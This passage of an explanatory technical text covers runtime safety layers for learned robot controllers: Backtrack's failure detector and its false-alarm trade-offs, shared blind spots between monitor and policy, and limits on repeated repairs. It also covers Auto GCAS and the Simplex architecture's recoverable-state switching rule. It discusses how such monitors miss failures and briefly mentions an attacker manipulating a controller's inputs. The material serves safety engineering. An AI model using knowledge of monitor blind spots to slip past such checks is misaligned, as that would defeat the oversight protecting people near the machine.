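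Landeg and Tambe's detector for π0.5 shows how quickly false alarms accumulate. They tested it on 2,772 recorded runs, 135 of which had failed. With an alarm threshold of 0.99, it detected 80 per cent of the failures and raised false alarms in 2.0 per cent of the good runs. Lowering the threshold to 0.90 increased these rates to 96 and 6.1 per cent. It caught about 22 more failures but raised 108 more false alarms, about five for each additional failure. These figures come from a sample of moments in each run, and both rates could be higher in use if the detector checks more often.

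The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how much harm an interruption does. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) contrasts a lift with a fighter aircraft. If lift doors reopen when nobody is in the way, people lose a few seconds, but the doors must not close on someone. The aircraft's Auto GCAS system takes over from the pilot to prevent a crash into the ground. During its development, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off. They would then lose its protection on later flights too, and the break-even formulas leave out this loss if they count only the interruption.

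The developers therefore ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. In a 1995 study of how late the system should act, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the developers did not consider an intervention a nuisance if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the aircraft could still pull up.

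### Errors the layer shares with the policy

Backtrack's detector reads the activations of the policy it monitors. This saves computing power, but the detector may share the policy's blind spots. If glare hides the edge of a bowl, the activations may encode the wrong position for the bowl, and the detector has no other information about where the bowl is.

A detector can be much less useful than its average accuracy suggests when the same inputs cause errors in both the policy and the detector. Suppose a policy fails in 5 per cent of runs and the detector normally misses a tenth of failures, so 0.5 per cent of all runs fail without an alarm. If a fifth of the failures come from misleading images, and the detector always misses those failures, it misses 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 28 per cent of failures overall, and 1.4 per cent of all runs fail without an alarm.

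Landeg and Tambe did not measure shared errors directly. Only 29 of their 30,000 runs with Backtrack failed without an alarm, so the detector missed few failures entirely on these tasks. But it had trained on runs from the same simulated suites, so this result is little evidence of how it would handle glare or a displaced camera. They also compared detectors that read the network at different stages of processing and found no clear difference in how much they improved recovery. That comparison can't rule out shared errors either, because every stage depends on the same camera images.

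Information from outside the policy's view of the scene can help a monitor detect faults. The surgical monitor, for example, was far better at detecting a frozen camera when it also used the robot's commands. A more direct test would be to disturb the policy's camera and compare Backtrack's detector with one that uses a separate camera.

### Repeated alarms

A repair may leave the agent in a state that sets off the same alarm again. An oversensitive detector makes this worse, as with the 2006 Q-learner that kept discarding its policy.

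| System | Limit |
|---|---|
| Q-learner with graded responses | Three anomalies before a response, then a wait of 2,000 turns |
| Backtrack | A wait of 50 steps after each retreat; three retreats per run |
| ResonAct | The problem must persist for several checks in a row |
| MetaSkill | One change of method; one targeted repair after a failed review |
| MARS | 75 rounds of search |
| Map of gaits | 20 trials |

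Requiring several signs of trouble filters out brief anomalies, as long as the signs are independent. The graded Q-learner ignored further signs of slow or low rewards for 50 turns after the first, because it could otherwise count one slow period three times. Waiting after a repair gives it time to work, but the agent may miss a new problem in the meantime. A cap on repairs limits the total damage, but once the agent reaches the cap, it has to continue without help or stop.

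Repeated repairs can also use up the time the agent needs to finish. This may be why, at an alarm threshold of 0.90 on LIBERO-Long, Backtrack's longer retreats made π0.5 worse while retreats of exactly 50 steps raised its success by 0.8 points. Three retreats of 150 steps take 450 steps, and the policy may need another 450 to retrace them, which would leave 140 of the run's 1,040 steps. The longer retreats also returned the arm to different positions, which could explain part of the difference.

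Landeg and Tambe found less evidence about the best limits. With one to five retreats allowed per run, π0.5's success rate stayed between 95.7 and 96.3 per cent, with no clear pattern. In MetaWorld, the gain rose from 2.4 to 4.0 points at one threshold and from 3.1 to 3.6 at another when the wait doubled from 50 to 100 steps. The margins of error overlap in both cases, so the longer wait may not have caused the improvement.

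### Unsafe retreats and unmonitored monitors

Many repair layers rely on stopping as a last resort, but stopping isn't always safe. A walking robot with one foot in the air will fall if its motors switch off. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a car or a helicopter-like aircraft can stop, whereas an ordinary aeroplane has to keep flying, for instance in a circle over clear ground. A spacecraft may need an orbit that keeps it away from other objects.

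A retreat that is usually safe can also be dangerous at the wrong moment. Auto GCAS must not start its manoeuvre while the aircraft is refuelling in the air, landing or flying too slowly. The tests of Backtrack do not measure this kind of harm, because they record only whether the robot completed its task. If the arm knocked over a glass as it reversed and then finished the task, the run would count as a success.

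The repair layer itself can fail, as Remote Agent did during the deadlock on Deep Space One. Hobbs and colleagues describe two simple checks for such failures. Each component can send a regular "heartbeat" signal, so a missing signal reveals a crash, and the layer can reject sensor readings outside a reasonable range. Auto GCAS needs such checks because a faulty navigation reading could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground.

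Each additional monitor could also have a fault, so adding more doesn't solve the problem. At some point, engineers need a layer simple enough to verify.

### The Simplex architecture

One way to build such a layer is the *Simplex architecture*, which dates from about 1997 according to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017). An unverified advanced controller does the task well, a simple baseline controller can keep the machine safe, and a decision module chooses which of the two is in charge. Engineers verify the baseline controller and the decision module before use. Simplex is a form of *runtime assurance*, a family of methods that check a controller's commands during operation and replace or modify unsafe ones.

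*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as a separation of capability from authority. A neural network can propose any action, but it controls the machine only while the safety conditions hold. The baseline controller does not have to be able to do the same task.

The decision module must switch to the baseline controller while that controller can still prevent an accident. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *admissible* if it satisfies all the safety limits, and *recoverable* if the baseline controller can also keep the machine within those limits from then on. A car speeding towards a wall half a metre away is in an admissible state, since it hasn't hit anything, but the state isn't recoverable because it is too late to stop.

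*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the switching rule with a rover whose baseline controller brakes as hard as it can. The rover's state is recoverable if its stopping distance, v²/(2a) at speed v and maximum deceleration a, is less than the distance to the nearest obstacle.

As an example with invented numbers, a rover drives at 4 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 4 metres to stop. An obstacle is 5 metres ahead. Every tenth of a second, the neural controller proposes to continue at the same speed, which would take the rover another 0.4 metres forward:

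1. The first step would leave 4.6 metres. This is more than 4, so the decision module allows it.
2. The second step would leave 4.2 metres, and the module allows this too.
3. The third step would leave 3.8 metres, which is too short to stop in. The module rejects it and applies the brakes.
4. The rover stops 0.2 metres from the obstacle.

If the module had waited until the rover was less than 4 metres away, it would have acted too late. The rule works because it checks the state that the proposed action would lead to. If the rover starts in a recoverable state, it stays in one whatever the neural network proposes, because every approved action leads to another recoverable state and so, by definition, does braking.

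This proof does not require the module to predict whether the task will fail, so there is no detection rate to estimate. Engineers also don't need to repeat the proof when they replace the network, as long as the machine and the safety limits stay the same. The module can still interrupt too often if its estimate of the recoverable states is too cautious.

Auto GCAS applies the same idea to a human pilot. It predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled level and pulled up, and takes over when that path would come too close to the terrain, without diagnosing why the pilot has not responded. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness over Arizona, and his F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues report that the system levelled the aircraft and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

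### Returning control to a neural network

In the traditional version of Simplex, the baseline controller keeps control once it takes over. The rover stays safe but never reaches its goal. If control returned as soon as the state was safe, the two controllers might alternate rapidly, which can wear out motors and make the movement jerky.

Phan and colleagues give two rules for returning control to a neural network. The decision module can simulate the network for a number of steps and hand back control only if no new switch would occur in that time. Or it can wait until the machine is well away from the point where another switch would be needed. They used the first rule for an artificial pancreas and the second for a rover among obstacles. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a system that also switches in both directions, and returns control when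 the system is safe and stable.

Phan and colleagues continue to train the network while the baseline controller runs the system. The network proposes actions that aren't carried out, and a simulation shows where each would have led. The network receives a penalty for any action that would have taken the system out of the recoverable states. A frozen policy could use the same switching rules, but it couldn't learn from its mistakes in this way.

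Phan and colleagues also found that a safety layer can harm a policy during training. They trained networks to balance a simulated pendulum, using two learning algorithms. In one version of the training, a safety layer replaced each unsafe action with a safe one, and the network learned only from the replacement. In the other, the network received a penalty for the unsafe action, and the layer then ended the attempt safely. When tested from 1,000 starting positions, networks from the first version proposed unsafe actions in every test, whereas those from the second never did. Networks in the first version had got no feedback on their unsafe actions, so they still depended on the layer to correct them.

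Simplex can also protect a neural controller from deliberately misleading inputs. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) tests it on a simulated microgrid, a small power network with several energy sources. The microgrid stayed within its safety limits even when an attacker manipulated the neural controller's inputs. The baseline controller took over only shortly before a violation would have become unavoidable, so the switching rule was not overly cautious.

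### A hand-built model of what is safe

The guarantee depends on what the designer has specified, which for the rover includes the safety limits, the maximum deceleration and the way braking changes its speed. If the ground is wet and the rover can brake at only 1 metre per second squared, it needs 8 metres to stop. It would still start braking 4.2 metres from the obstacle, and would hit it at about 2.8 metres per second. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees are invalid if the real machine differs significantly from its model.

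The designer can allow for such differences by assuming the worst case within some range. A rover that always assumes wet ground is safe on both wet and dry ground, but on dry ground it slows down much earlier than it needs to. The designer still has to choose the range, and ice might be outside it.

Researchers have tried to reduce the work this takes. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to prove in advance that the baseline controller is safe. The system checks each backup plan during operation, and if the baseline controller produces an unsafe one, the machine can follow the last plan that passed. The researchers used this method to prevent collisions in groups of simulated F-16s under neural controllers that occasionally gave unsafe commands. The check still needs a model to predict where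 a plan leads. The microgrid researchers hope to learn the unknown parts of such a model from data, but they used a hand-built one in their experiments.

The decision module also needs the machine's current state. Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers can observe it fully, and note that reconstructing missing information from past observations is prone to error. If the rover's distance sensor fails to detect a fence, the module won't stop the neural network from driving into it. Simplex therefore doesn't protect against a sensor's errors if the neural network and the module both depend on that sensor.

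In a household robot with a VLA, a decision module could enforce a designer's limits on the arm's speed, force and joint angles. It could also check a repair layer's commands, so that the arm would obey these limits even when retreating. It is much harder to write a model that predicts whether a wet cup will slip or a stack of plates will topple. Without such a model, the module may keep the arm from moving dangerously fast around people but still let it drop the cup.
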